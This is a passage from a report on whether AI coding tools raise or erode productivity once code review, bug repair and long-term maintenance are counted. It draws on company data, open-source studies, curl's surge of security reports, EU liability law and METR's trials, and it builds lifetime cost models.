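| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

(The first three rows set the starting level at 100.)

The share of pull requests with no human review roughly tripled, but their number rose about ninefold, from 11 of the original 100 to about 99 of the 310 that replaced them. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

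Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, even when the researchers compared changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. The delay probably comes from reviewers needing longer to read and discuss the code, though the labelled changes may also have been harder in ways the data don't record.

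Developers did some of the extra work in their own time. The share of activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%, and the average developer was active on about one more day a month. The company's spending on Claude Code, which by then had replaced Cursor as its main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At 44 pull requests per developer per month, that is about $19 per pull request, far less than the cost of an engineer's time for even a short review.

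This company was close to an ideal place to adopt AI. It had unlimited budgets and many new projects, and it could afford a second layer of automated review. Projects elsewhere show some of the same strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that developers in leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line.

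### What flat reverts leave out

The company's share of reverts declined slightly over the period, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence that quality held up.

Reverts per developer rose 40% with AI use. Pull requests overall rose faster, by 80%, but someone still had to handle the additional reverts. The revert count also misses faults that developers fix without undoing the original change.

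Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6-fold, faster than any other kind that He and colleagues report. Without records from the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults they finally had time for or new faults in AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. But the data didn't show which files each fix touched, so this check could easily miss a link between AI-written changes and later fixes.

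Counting reverts also misses code that works but is hard to change. For example, nobody would revert the online shop's four copies of the discount calculation. The study didn't measure customer-facing incidents or maintainability, and it ended when most of the AI-written code was only months old.

### Does the rework land on senior developers?

The idea that AI helps beginners write more while experts clean up after them comes largely from *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft between July 2020 and July 2022. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 that officially supported five programming languages, so they compared projects in those languages with projects in seven others.

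After the release, projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines and received 4.3% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Each pull request also needed slightly more rework, with 2.4% more commits added after submission. Core contributors, the quarter who were most active before the release, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits.

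These figures don't establish that reviewing displaced the experts' own work. Xu and colleagues calculate that each core contributor reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews are unlikely to take as much time as 164 commits, so something else probably explains most of the drop. One possible cause is the way the researchers formed the groups. People picked for an unusually busy year tend to be less busy the next year, and those picked for a quiet year tend to be busier, with or without Copilot. Comparing core contributors only with equally active people in the other languages would remove this effect. The researchers write that they estimated each group separately, but their printed equation has no term for how core contributors in general changed over time.

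The data also come from early autocomplete, and the researchers couldn't see who used it. In the company that ordered a doubling, senior and staff engineers raised their output by about 40% after they adopted AI, at least as much as junior engineers did. Experts with good tools may therefore gain too, but they still have to read what everyone else produces. The evidence for more reviewing is fairly consistent, but the evidence that experts write less is thin.

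### What developers themselves report

Records of pull requests don't show how the work feels or who gets blamed when it goes wrong. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. Almost all used AI several times a day, and 96% found it helpful.

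When asked to describe a problem that AI had caused, 109 people gave usable answers. Rework was the most common theme, with 33 mentions, and 11 people described extra review. One respondent's team spent two days debugging an AI-written module before rewriting it from scratch. Another had inherited a six-stage approval system in which changing one value meant editing six places, much like the shop's copied discount code. One interviewee had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and had still not opened every file after two weeks of review.

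Managers' expectations contributed to this. Nearly half the respondents reported unrealistic productivity targets, and about as many reported poorer code review. One admitted releasing AI-generated code without review because of a deadline. Skipping review saves the code's author time but leaves the risk with whoever is on duty when the code fails. One interviewee worried that heavily AI-written code "basically belongs to no one anymore", while another said that when a fault reaches production, "we're the ones to blame".

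The survey's respondents volunteered through social media, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The questions on debt mostly asked whether they agreed with a negative statement, which tends to raise agreement. Respondents also described benefits. Of the 118 who answered a question about AI reducing technical debt, 46 mentioned refactoring and 31 mentioned writing tests. The study is good evidence of how the extra work arises, but it can't show how much there is.

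Part of the cost never appears in a budget. MIT's *The hidden costs of coding with generative AI* (2026) reports that developers often "sneak in" fixes for technical debt during other maintenance, because their leaders rarely approve time for it. A manager who sees only the faster first version would then overestimate how much AI saved.

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that would shift some of this extra work back to the teams that produce the code. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, and work on it would stop if they couldn't. They designed the audits for companies that build the most advanced AI models, where code that nobody understands is most dangerous. At an ordinary company, a manager would achieve some of the same effect by asking the author to explain a change before approving it.

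### Who repairs the code an agent wrote?

Two studies of open-source projects count different things, so their results seem to contradict each other. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people make 83% of the later changes to files that agents created. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that the same agent that wrote a faulty change usually repairs it. Both draw on AIDev, the collection of agents' pull requests that several survival studies also used.

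| | Sawada and colleagues | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 508 files that agents created | 6,774 merged pull requests by agents |
| What counts as later work | Every later commit to the file | A later pull request that repairs the specific change |
| How long they followed it | At least six months | 30 days |
| How they recognised an agent | Its own account on the commit | AIDev's label for the whole pull request |
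| Codex | Left out | Included |
| Result | People made 83.2% of 1,543 commits | The same agent opened 69.6% of 263 fixes, people 27.4% |

Suppose an agent writes the shop's discount feature and fixes the negative price a week later. Over the next six months, people make eight commits to the same file, to add a holiday offer or reword a message, for example. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would count the agent as doing all the fixing, while Sawada and colleagues would count people as doing eight ninths of the maintenance. Both are correct, because bug fixes were only 12% of the later commits to agent-created files.

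The 83% is probably somewhat too high, because Sawada and colleagues recognised agents only by their own accounts, which misses nearly all of Claude Code's signed commits, as Khosravani and Mockus showed. Still, people made most of the changes. Rahman and colleagues counted with and without the lines that name an agent as co-author, and found that people made most changes to agents' code either way, and 87.7% of the commits that modified it. All this code dates from 2025 or earlier. Agents now draft a much larger share of all changes, so their share of the maintenance has probably grown too.

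Agents' changes need repair more often, and Xia and Miller also found more bug fixes to AI-written lines. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (interval 1.10 to 2.39). But both rates are low, at 3.7% for agents' changes and 2.3% for people's, or about 37 and 23 per thousand merged changes. If the shares of fixes written by people hold, people would write about 10 of the 37 fixes for agents' changes and about 20 of the 23 for their own.

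People may write fewer repairs when agents write the code, but they still have to notice the fault, ask the agent to fix it and decide whether the repair is right. Neither study measured how much time that takes. People opened 38% of the fixes to Codex's changes, the highest share among the widely used agents, compared with 5% of the fixes to Copilot's.

### The flood of reports at curl

Open-source maintainers face the same growth in work but have fewer ways to respond. They have no extra sales to pay for more reviewers, and strangers can add to their work at any time. The best-documented case is curl, a tool for transferring data. It runs in perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. No company owns it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago, works on it full-time with help from a small team.

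In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid rewards for reports of security holes. Researchers found 87 real vulnerabilities and earned more than $100,000. For years, over 15% of the reports were real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent long, confident reports that language models had invented. Stenberg first tried a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. Curl ended the rewards on 31 January 2026.

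The rewards attracted so many bad reports because language models made it worthwhile to send reports that were unlikely to be right. The average reward was about $1,150. If writing a report by hand took a day of work worth $400, it was worth sending only if its chance of being right was above about 35%. If a language model drafts the report in ten minutes, at a cost of $10, a 1% chance is enough. The reporter's calculation leaves out the maintainers' time. If checking a report takes three hours, the team spent about 20 hours for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports were valid and 60 hours when 5% were.

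Economists call such a cost an externality, meaning that one person's decision imposes it on others who didn't agree to it and aren't paid for it. Factory smoke is the usual example. In software, a person who submits a careless change or report saves time at the expense of whoever has to check it. Ending the rewards removed most of the reporter's gain. Stenberg also considered charging a small fee for each report, so that reporters would bear part of the cost. He rejected the idea because international payments are troublesome and a fee would also keep out people with real findings.

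The junk reports stopped, but the ones that replaced them were harder to dismiss. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how reports became both better and more numerous from March, after curl returned to its old reporting platform without paying rewards. By late May, the project was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). For each report, the team has to check the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the fault entered the code and publish an explanation. Halfway through one release cycle, the team already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting, a record for the project. Stenberg, who typically works 50 hours a week on curl, wrote that he was working more than ever before and that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time.

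Much of this work concerns code that people wrote years ago, so it isn't a cost of AI-generated code. AI has made faults much easier to find, but not equally easy to handle. Users benefit, since every valid report leads to a repair, and nearly all the recent vulnerabilities have been minor. Companies that build curl into their products get the repairs free. Some pay for support, and Stenberg has asked more of them to do so, though he doesn't expect much to change.

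Curl may be an extreme case. During 2025, comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node, saw no meaningful rise in reports. By April 2026, other projects were affected too. In an informal poll by Stenberg, more than twenty said they were receiving more security reports of decent quality, though people with the problem were more likely to answer.

### Rules for strangers, and what the models predict

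Other projects have had more trouble with unwanted pull requests than with security reports. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-assisted contributions in 2024, citing quality, copyright and ethics. In January 2026, the drawing library tldraw began automatically closing all pull requests from outsiders. A ban on AI code is hard to enforce because there is no reliable way to tell whether AI wrote a finished piece of code. Rejecting all outside pull requests avoids this problem, but it also turns away newcomers who might have become maintainers. There may be many such people, since Xu and colleagues found that the least active contributors did much more after Copilot arrived.

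In the economic model in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), Koren, Békés and colleagues assume that many maintainers earn their living from people who read the documentation and then buy a paid version, hire the author or sponsor the project. When an agent picks the package and writes the code that uses it, nobody visits the project, so fewer people support it even as more people use it. In the model, if maintainers earn only through such direct contact, fewer people start and share projects, average quality falls, and society ends up worse off even though each programmer is more productive.

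The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Projects that earn money from support contracts, as curl does, or that large companies develop for their own use, would lose much less. The model is most convincing for small, popular packages whose developers make their money by selling something else to visitors. The loss it describes would not appear in a company's accounts until a package the company relies on stopped receiving repairs.

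### When the cost reaches users

Users are the last people the cost can fall on. Software licences usually exclude as much liability as the law allows, so a customer who loses an afternoon to a broken checkout rarely gets compensation. The terms of service for AI coding tools likewise consistently make the tool's user legally responsible for the generated code, according to research by Treude cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. A company that releases faulty AI-written code therefore can't expect the toolmaker to pay for the damage.

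The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, whether it comes on a disc or runs in the cloud. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it replaces rules from 1985 that left the status of software unclear. People harmed by software have to prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A company also remains liable if it fails to provide the security updates that keep a product safe, and it can't avoid this liability through its licence terms.

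Liability that doesn't depend on carelessness matters a lot for AI-generated code because a company can't defend itself by arguing that an agent wrote the faulty line or that a reviewer approved it in good faith. A company that skips review may therefore have to pay for the resulting harm itself.

But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. A customer could claim if an app wiped their photographs, but not if a checkout charged the wrong price, because that is a purely financial loss. A leak of customers' addresses wouldn't be covered by itself either, although data protection law may give them another way to claim. Businesses can't claim at all. Customers would therefore get no compensation under this law for the money or time they lose to most of the failures that the online shop is likely to cause.

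The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, directly regulates the upkeep of hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to design products securely and repair vulnerabilities free of charge for a support period, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that sells an AI-built app will have to include the cost of those repairs in its price or risk having to cover it itself.

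Both laws largely exempt volunteers who publish open-source code without a commercial purpose, and place the duty on companies that build the code into products. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a security flaw in an open-source component must tell its maintainers and, where appropriate, share any fix it has written. A project like curl could therefore get even more reports, but more of them should include a fix. The act doesn't require companies to pay the maintainers. It also mostly excludes ordinary websites, so a site like Moltbook, which exposed its users' messages and email addresses, would probably not be covered unless it also supplied an app.

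## How much of the productivity gain is left once maintenance is counted?

Some of the gain probably survives, but nobody has measured how much. The main studies of AI's effect on programming stop when a developer finishes a task, merges a pull request or publishes a release, and most of the work on a successful program comes later. In a simple cost model with plausible but uncertain inputs, about half of the time saving remains. If AI speeds up writing the first version but not maintaining it, the saving can disappear.

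### Three companies, 26% more pull requests

The largest randomized evidence comes from companies that gave GitHub Copilot to some developers before others. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three such experiments, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Developers who used Copilot, which was still an autocomplete tool, completed 26% more pull requests a week (confidence interval about 6% to 46%).

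The 26% estimate is less certain than the number of developers suggests. The gain was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's differed reliably from zero. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants, and including a rough estimate from it lowers the average to 21%. The 26% also covers only the people who used Copilot. Between 30% and 40% of the engineers never tried it, so the gain across a whole workforce would be nearer 17%.

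The experiments lasted between two and eight months, after which the companies gave everyone access to Copilot. By January 2024, 64% of the developers in Microsoft's control group had adopted it, compared with 76% of those who got it first. The difference between the groups was by then too small for the experiment to show whether code written with Copilot took more work to maintain.

The study's only measure of quality was the share of builds that succeeded. The overall fall of 5.5% could be due to chance, but the 17% fall at Accenture probably wasn't. A failed build is usually a brief problem for the developer, and it is weak evidence of whether the code will be hard to change two years later.

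Poor work can also increase the number of pull requests. If the online shop's developer adds the discount feature in one pull request and fixes the negative price in another, she has completed two tasks by this measure, while a developer who gets the feature right the first time has completed one.

Two of the six authors, Jaffe and Peng, work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Random assignment limits how far that interest could have affected the result. Cui and colleagues also reported both the weak estimates and the abandoned experiment. Microsoft's interest is a better reason to run a similar trial at a company that doesn't sell the tool than to discard this one.

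### METR's trials, and a misleading minus sign

By contrast, a trial that timed individual tasks found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The developers chose the tasks themselves, and each task was randomly assigned to allow AI or not. The data cover February to June 2025. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, according to Bowley (2026) in *METR's developer productivity research*.

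These tasks were mostly maintenance, because the developers were working on existing programs. The trial is therefore better evidence about the speed of later work than about the speed of writing a first version. But it measured AI's effect on developers only until they finished each task, so it didn't measure how the resulting code affected the next person to work on it.

A single trial like METR's can't settle whether AI speeds up or slows down work. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* assumes that results would vary between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, further trials could plausibly find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more.

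In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, which it described the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The ten developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR reports this as a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown, but the minus sign refers to time. In the first trial, developers took 19% more time with AI. The 47 new developers in the second experiment took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

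Both intervals include zero, and METR doesn't trust either estimate. Its main concern is that many people no longer want to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it.

An experiment can miss a large gain if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine hours with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 120 hours to 76, or by 37%. If she withholds the last two tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

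METR lists other problems:

- It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.
- Some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.
- Some left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI.
- Some said that the quality of the code, or the amount of tests and documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI.

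The last of these matters most for maintenance. If a developer finishes sooner with AI but writes fewer tests, part of the time saved is work put off until later. If she uses the spare time to write more tests, the measured saving is too small. The experiment's results don't show which of these happened.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The posts Bowley set out to correct, which announced an 18% productivity boost, were therefore right about the direction of the effect but too certain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot. The larger speedup on those tasks fits METR's worry about the tasks developers withheld.

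### Newer and larger numbers from METR

METR has since tried other methods, which have produced much higher numbers. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's trial had measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025, though with different participants. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much perceived and measured gains had differed before.

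Another approach estimates the gain from records of real work. METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven people. The researcher who ran the analysis considers this a soft upper limit and believes the true gain is substantially lower. One likely reason is that people use agents for tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand.

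In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. With Claude Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial compared two AI models, so it can't show the gain over working without AI. It also measured how fast the program ran, not how easily somebody else could change it.

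The benefits of better models may be less clear in everyday work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examines the weeks in June 2026 when American export controls cut off all access to Fable 5. It compares the pull requests of people who had been using the model with those of people who never had. It measures the share of pull requests that projects merged, so this study, too, does not cover later maintenance.

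### From 180% more commits to 30% more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), follows AI's effect further towards users than any other study. It tracks more than 100,000 GitHub developers for up to 30 weeks after they adopted an AI tool. The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, then compared how the two changed. They used the earlier period because many people who seem not to use AI now probably do so without leaving a trace.

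The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents finish a task by themselves.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
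| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | about 30% |

The gain shrinks at nearly every stage from writing code to releasing it. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity because agents write wordy code, but wordiness can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the fact that people still have to review, combine and publish the work.

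Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair, because the 180% includes commits by autonomous agents and the 30% includes nothing equivalent. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%. Both numbers are also averages of each person's percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 150. Among the most active quarter of developers, commits rose by 21% with autocomplete, 62% with interactive agents and 7% with autonomous ones, for a total of about 90%, or half of the 180%.

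The release estimate is the least reliable in the table because it covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which excluded most of the sample. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and for Codex were about 1% and 0%. The tools may differ that much, or developers who chose Claude Code may have been more likely to have something ready to publish.

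As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, but some probably reflects people adopting tools when they are about to be busy. This bias is far too small to explain AI's effect on commits, but the effect on releases is only about 30%, so even a modest bias would matter there.

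Demirer and two colleagues used confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot. None of them lists a Microsoft affiliation, although Demirer and Musolff also worked with Microsoft's researchers on the Copilot experiments. Their main finding, that most of the extra code never becomes extra releases, is not favorable to Copilot.

### What a count of releases leaves out

Release counts capture some costs that commit counts miss. If a reviewer rejects an agent's pull request, or the team spends a week repairing it before launch, the release comes later or not at all. Code that nobody finishes doesn't count either. So the 30% already accounts for a good deal of rework and is a better guide to the lasting gain than the 180%.

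It can also reflect some technical debt, provided the debt slows people down within 30 weeks. The commits show no obvious slowdown, as they were still 109% higher for interactive agents at the end of the period. In the projects that adopted Cursor, by contrast, the burst of output faded after two months. But better models arrived during the period, and the effect among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Improving tools could therefore have hidden a slowdown caused by worse code.

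The data leave out costs that arise after the last recorded release, and some earlier costs count as a benefit because fixing a fault can add releases. Suppose the online shop publishes its discount feature on Monday, withdraws it on Wednesday because of the negative price, and publishes a repaired version on Friday. That counts as three releases, while a flawless launch would have counted as one. The researchers had no direct measure of quality to correct for this.

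App store data offer a rough check on whether the extra software is valuable. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or users may not have time to find them. Either way, many of them will cost little to maintain, because unused apps get no requests for changes. They also produce little value, so they are weak evidence of a large lasting productivity gain.

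Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises companies to move people towards the end of the process, which includes maintaining and updating products.

### Why unlimited code doesn't mean unlimited software

The researchers summarise the shrinking gain with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one ingredient makes up for a shortage of another. Bicycles need frames and wheels in fixed proportions, so a factory with spare wheels but no frames can't build more bicycles. The elasticity between frames and wheels is therefore zero. At 0.25, extra code helps only a little if people have no more time to review and combine it.

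Suppose that code and human effort count equally at some stage, and that AI multiplies the amount of code by A while the human effort doesn't change. Output is then multiplied by:

(½ × A^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Output rises by 21% with twice as much code and by just under 26% with ten times as much. If code becomes free and unlimited, the first term vanishes and output is multiplied by the cube root of 2, a rise of about 26%. Most of the gain comes from the first doubling, and after that output is limited mainly by people's time.

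The 26% is an illustration. When Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to their autocomplete results, the previous stage's output got a weight of about 75% and human effort about 25%, which raises the limit for a single stage to 59%. But code has to pass through five further stages before release, and each one shrinks the gain. Repeating the calculation five times gives a limit of about 9% more releases, even with unlimited code. Autocomplete, which roughly tripled the lines of code, already increased releases by about that much.

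Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than this limit allows, probably because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. A tool that helps people understand and check code should also be useful for maintenance.

The researchers describe the model as highly stylised. It assumes the same weights at every stage and a fixed amount of human effort at each. In practice, a developer who spends less time typing can spend more on review, so the true limits are probably higher. The model also ends at release. Maintenance would add more stages that depend on people, and the gain would shrink further at each unless AI helped there too.

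### A lifetime cost model

Since nobody has followed AI-assisted programs through their whole lives, a calculation has to stand in for the data. Suppose a program takes 100 hours to build and 233 to maintain, so that maintenance is 70% of the total, the old figure that papers on software often quote. The inputs here are illustrative, and the results are only as good as those inputs. The lifetime cost is:

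building hours × (1 − time saved on building) + maintenance hours × (1 + extra maintenance work) × (1 − time saved on maintenance)

For software that takes 100 hours to build and 233 hours to maintain, AI that cuts building time by 30% saves 30 hours if maintenance stays the same. A maintenance increase of about 13% would cancel that saving.

If AI also saves 30% of the time on every maintenance task, the program could need 61% more maintenance work before the gain disappeared. Building takes 70 hours, which leaves 263 of the original 333 for maintenance. At 70% of the usual time per task, those 263 hours are enough for work that would have taken 376 hours without AI, 61% more than the original 233 hours of maintenance.

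The table repeats the calculation for other maintenance shares, with building always at 100 hours.

| Maintenance share of lifetime hours | Extra maintenance that cancels the gain if AI helps only with building | Extra maintenance that cancels the gain if AI also saves 30% on maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 86% |
| 60% | 20% | 71% |
| 70% | 13% | 61% |
| 80% | 8% | 54% |

The share of work that goes to maintenance matters, but less than whether AI helps with that maintenance. Even if the first version and maintenance take equal amounts of work, a tool that speeds up only the first version leaves a fairly small productivity gain overall.

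There is decent evidence that AI helps with maintenance, since developers on existing products did much of the work in these studies. The agents' success at large migrations also supports this. But the help varies a great deal between tasks, and it was negative in METR's first trial.

### How much extra maintenance is likely?

Two studies of AI-assisted code give a rough idea of how much maintenance work might grow. Xia and Miller found that AI-written lines were corrected at 1.49 times the rate of human-written lines. If correcting errors is 17% of maintenance, as Glass estimated, that would add about 8% to the work. Oertel and colleagues found that people spent 28% longer per fault searching code they had made with AI than code they had written themselves. If understanding code takes 30% of a maintainer's time, that would make each task about 8% longer. Together, the two effects would add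 about 17%.

A 17% increase in maintenance work is more than the 13% that cancels the gain when AI helps only with building, but far less than the 61% that cancels it when AI also helps with maintenance. The next table shows the effect of a 17% increase when AI saves the same share of time on every task, before and after release. Without AI, the program takes 333 hours.

| Time saved on every task | Where the figure comes from | Lifetime hours with no extra maintenance | Lifetime hours with 17% more maintenance | Change from 333 hours |
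|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | METR, newly recruited developers | 320 | 359 | 8% more |
| 18% | METR, returning developers | 273 | 307 | 8% less |
| 21% | Cui and colleagues, pull requests | 265 | 297 | 11% less |
| 23% | Demirer and colleagues, releases | 256 | 288 | 14% less |
| 30% | Assumption | 233 | 262 | 21% less |

The figures for pull requests and releases are correct only if people worked the same hours as before. A developer who completes 26% more tasks in the same time spends 21% less time on each. Some developers at the company that ordered them to double their output worked longer hours, so they saved less time per task. The release figure also includes some rework, so it already counts part of the extra maintenance.

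With these inputs, AI has to save about 11% of the time on every task to offset the extra maintenance. If it saves around 20%, roughly half of the gain is left, and if it saves 30%, about 70% is left. METR considers it likely that current agents save more time than the tools in these studies did. If so, a larger share of the gain is left, as long as the code they write is no harder to maintain.

The 17% could easily be wrong. The rate of corrections has a wide interval, from 1.05 to 2.12. The extra time for understanding comes from one small experiment, whose baseline is people working on code they wrote themselves, although maintainers often inherit code from others anyway. The Cursor study implies that adding code took nearly 30% longer in projects whose complexity had risen as much as the adopters' did. Using that figure, AI would have to save about 17% of the time on every task to break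 even. With the highest plausible rate of corrections, and maintainers who know the AI's code no better than a stranger would, the extra work comes to almost 80%, and even a 30% saving on every task isn't enough to offset it.

A total of hours also leaves out when they are spent. Most companies would rather save an hour now and spend it later. If the shop spreads its maintenance evenly over five years and values an hour next year 10% less than an hour today, it takes about 17% more maintenance, rather than 13%, to cancel a 30% saving on building. Future models may also do the later work more cheaply, which would be another reason to postpone it.

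The consultant James Shore (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*. He defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent, and says delivery speed is only part of it. If the shop launches its discount codes in time for the holidays, the extra sales may be worth more than all the later repairs, but if customers never use the codes, the feature was a waste however quickly the team built it. The model gives the same result in both cases.

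### "Four times the maintenance cost"

Much larger figures circulate online. One claim is that AI-generated code costs four times as much to maintain by its second year, and another is that the cost rises 300% in 18 months. These may well be the same claim, since a 300% rise means four times the cost and 18 months falls in the second year. Neither appears to come from a published study.

The claim is unlikely to have a solid source because there has been so little time to produce one. Coding agents spread in the first half of 2025, so most teams' earliest agent-written code turned 18 months old only in the second half of 2026. Researchers would have had to record the cost of maintaining that code from the start, do the same for similar code written by people, and publish almost immediately. Autocomplete is older, but the studies of its users didn't follow maintenance costs for 18 months either.

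The claim also doesn't fit what researchers have measured. In the lifetime model, a fourfold rise would push maintenance from 233 hours to 933. Even if AI saved 30% of the time on every task, the program would take more than twice as many hours over its life as one written without AI. In the randomized trial by Borg and colleagues, the data made a slowdown of more than about 22% implausible for developers who inherited AI-assisted code. That trial was short and its tasks were small, but a fourfold difference should have been easy to detect.

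A company's total maintenance hours could still quadruple if it uses agents to build four times as many features and each needs as much upkeep as before. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the new features earn enough to pay for the extra hours. The total can rise without the code becoming harder to maintain, so a manager who wants to know whether AI has had that effect would have to compare the hours per change on similar features built with and without AI.

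## Do economic forecasts go wrong by leaving maintenance out?

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy leave out the extra maintenance that AI-written code may need, but the error is probably small for the economy as a whole. Programmers' work is only a small share of all costs, and official statistics may miss some of AI's benefits as well as some of its costs. The omission matters more for forecasts based mainly on coding, such as GitHub's early claim about global GDP and recent estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

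### From a task to a growth rate

Economists usually apply a rule called Hulten's theorem to turn savings on single tasks into a forecast. They multiply the affected tasks' share of the economy's costs by the average saving on those tasks.

Suppose programmers' work accounts for 2% of an economy's costs and AI makes it 30% cheaper. The economy saves 0.6%, or about 0.06% a year if adoption takes ten years. If extra maintenance later uses up half of the saving, the net saving on programmers' work falls to 15% and the economy's saving falls to 0.3%. This is realistic, since about half of a 20% time saving remained in the lifetime cost model.

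Such a forecast already includes ordinary maintenance, because the 2% covers everything programmers do, including repairs. But the method holds the amount of each kind of work fixed, so the forecast leaves out the extra time if AI leads to more repairs per feature or makes each repair slower.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the best-known cautious forecast, uses the same rule. It estimates that AI will profitably take over about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut the cost of each by about 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a rise of about 0.66% in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.

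### Which forecasts depend on coding?

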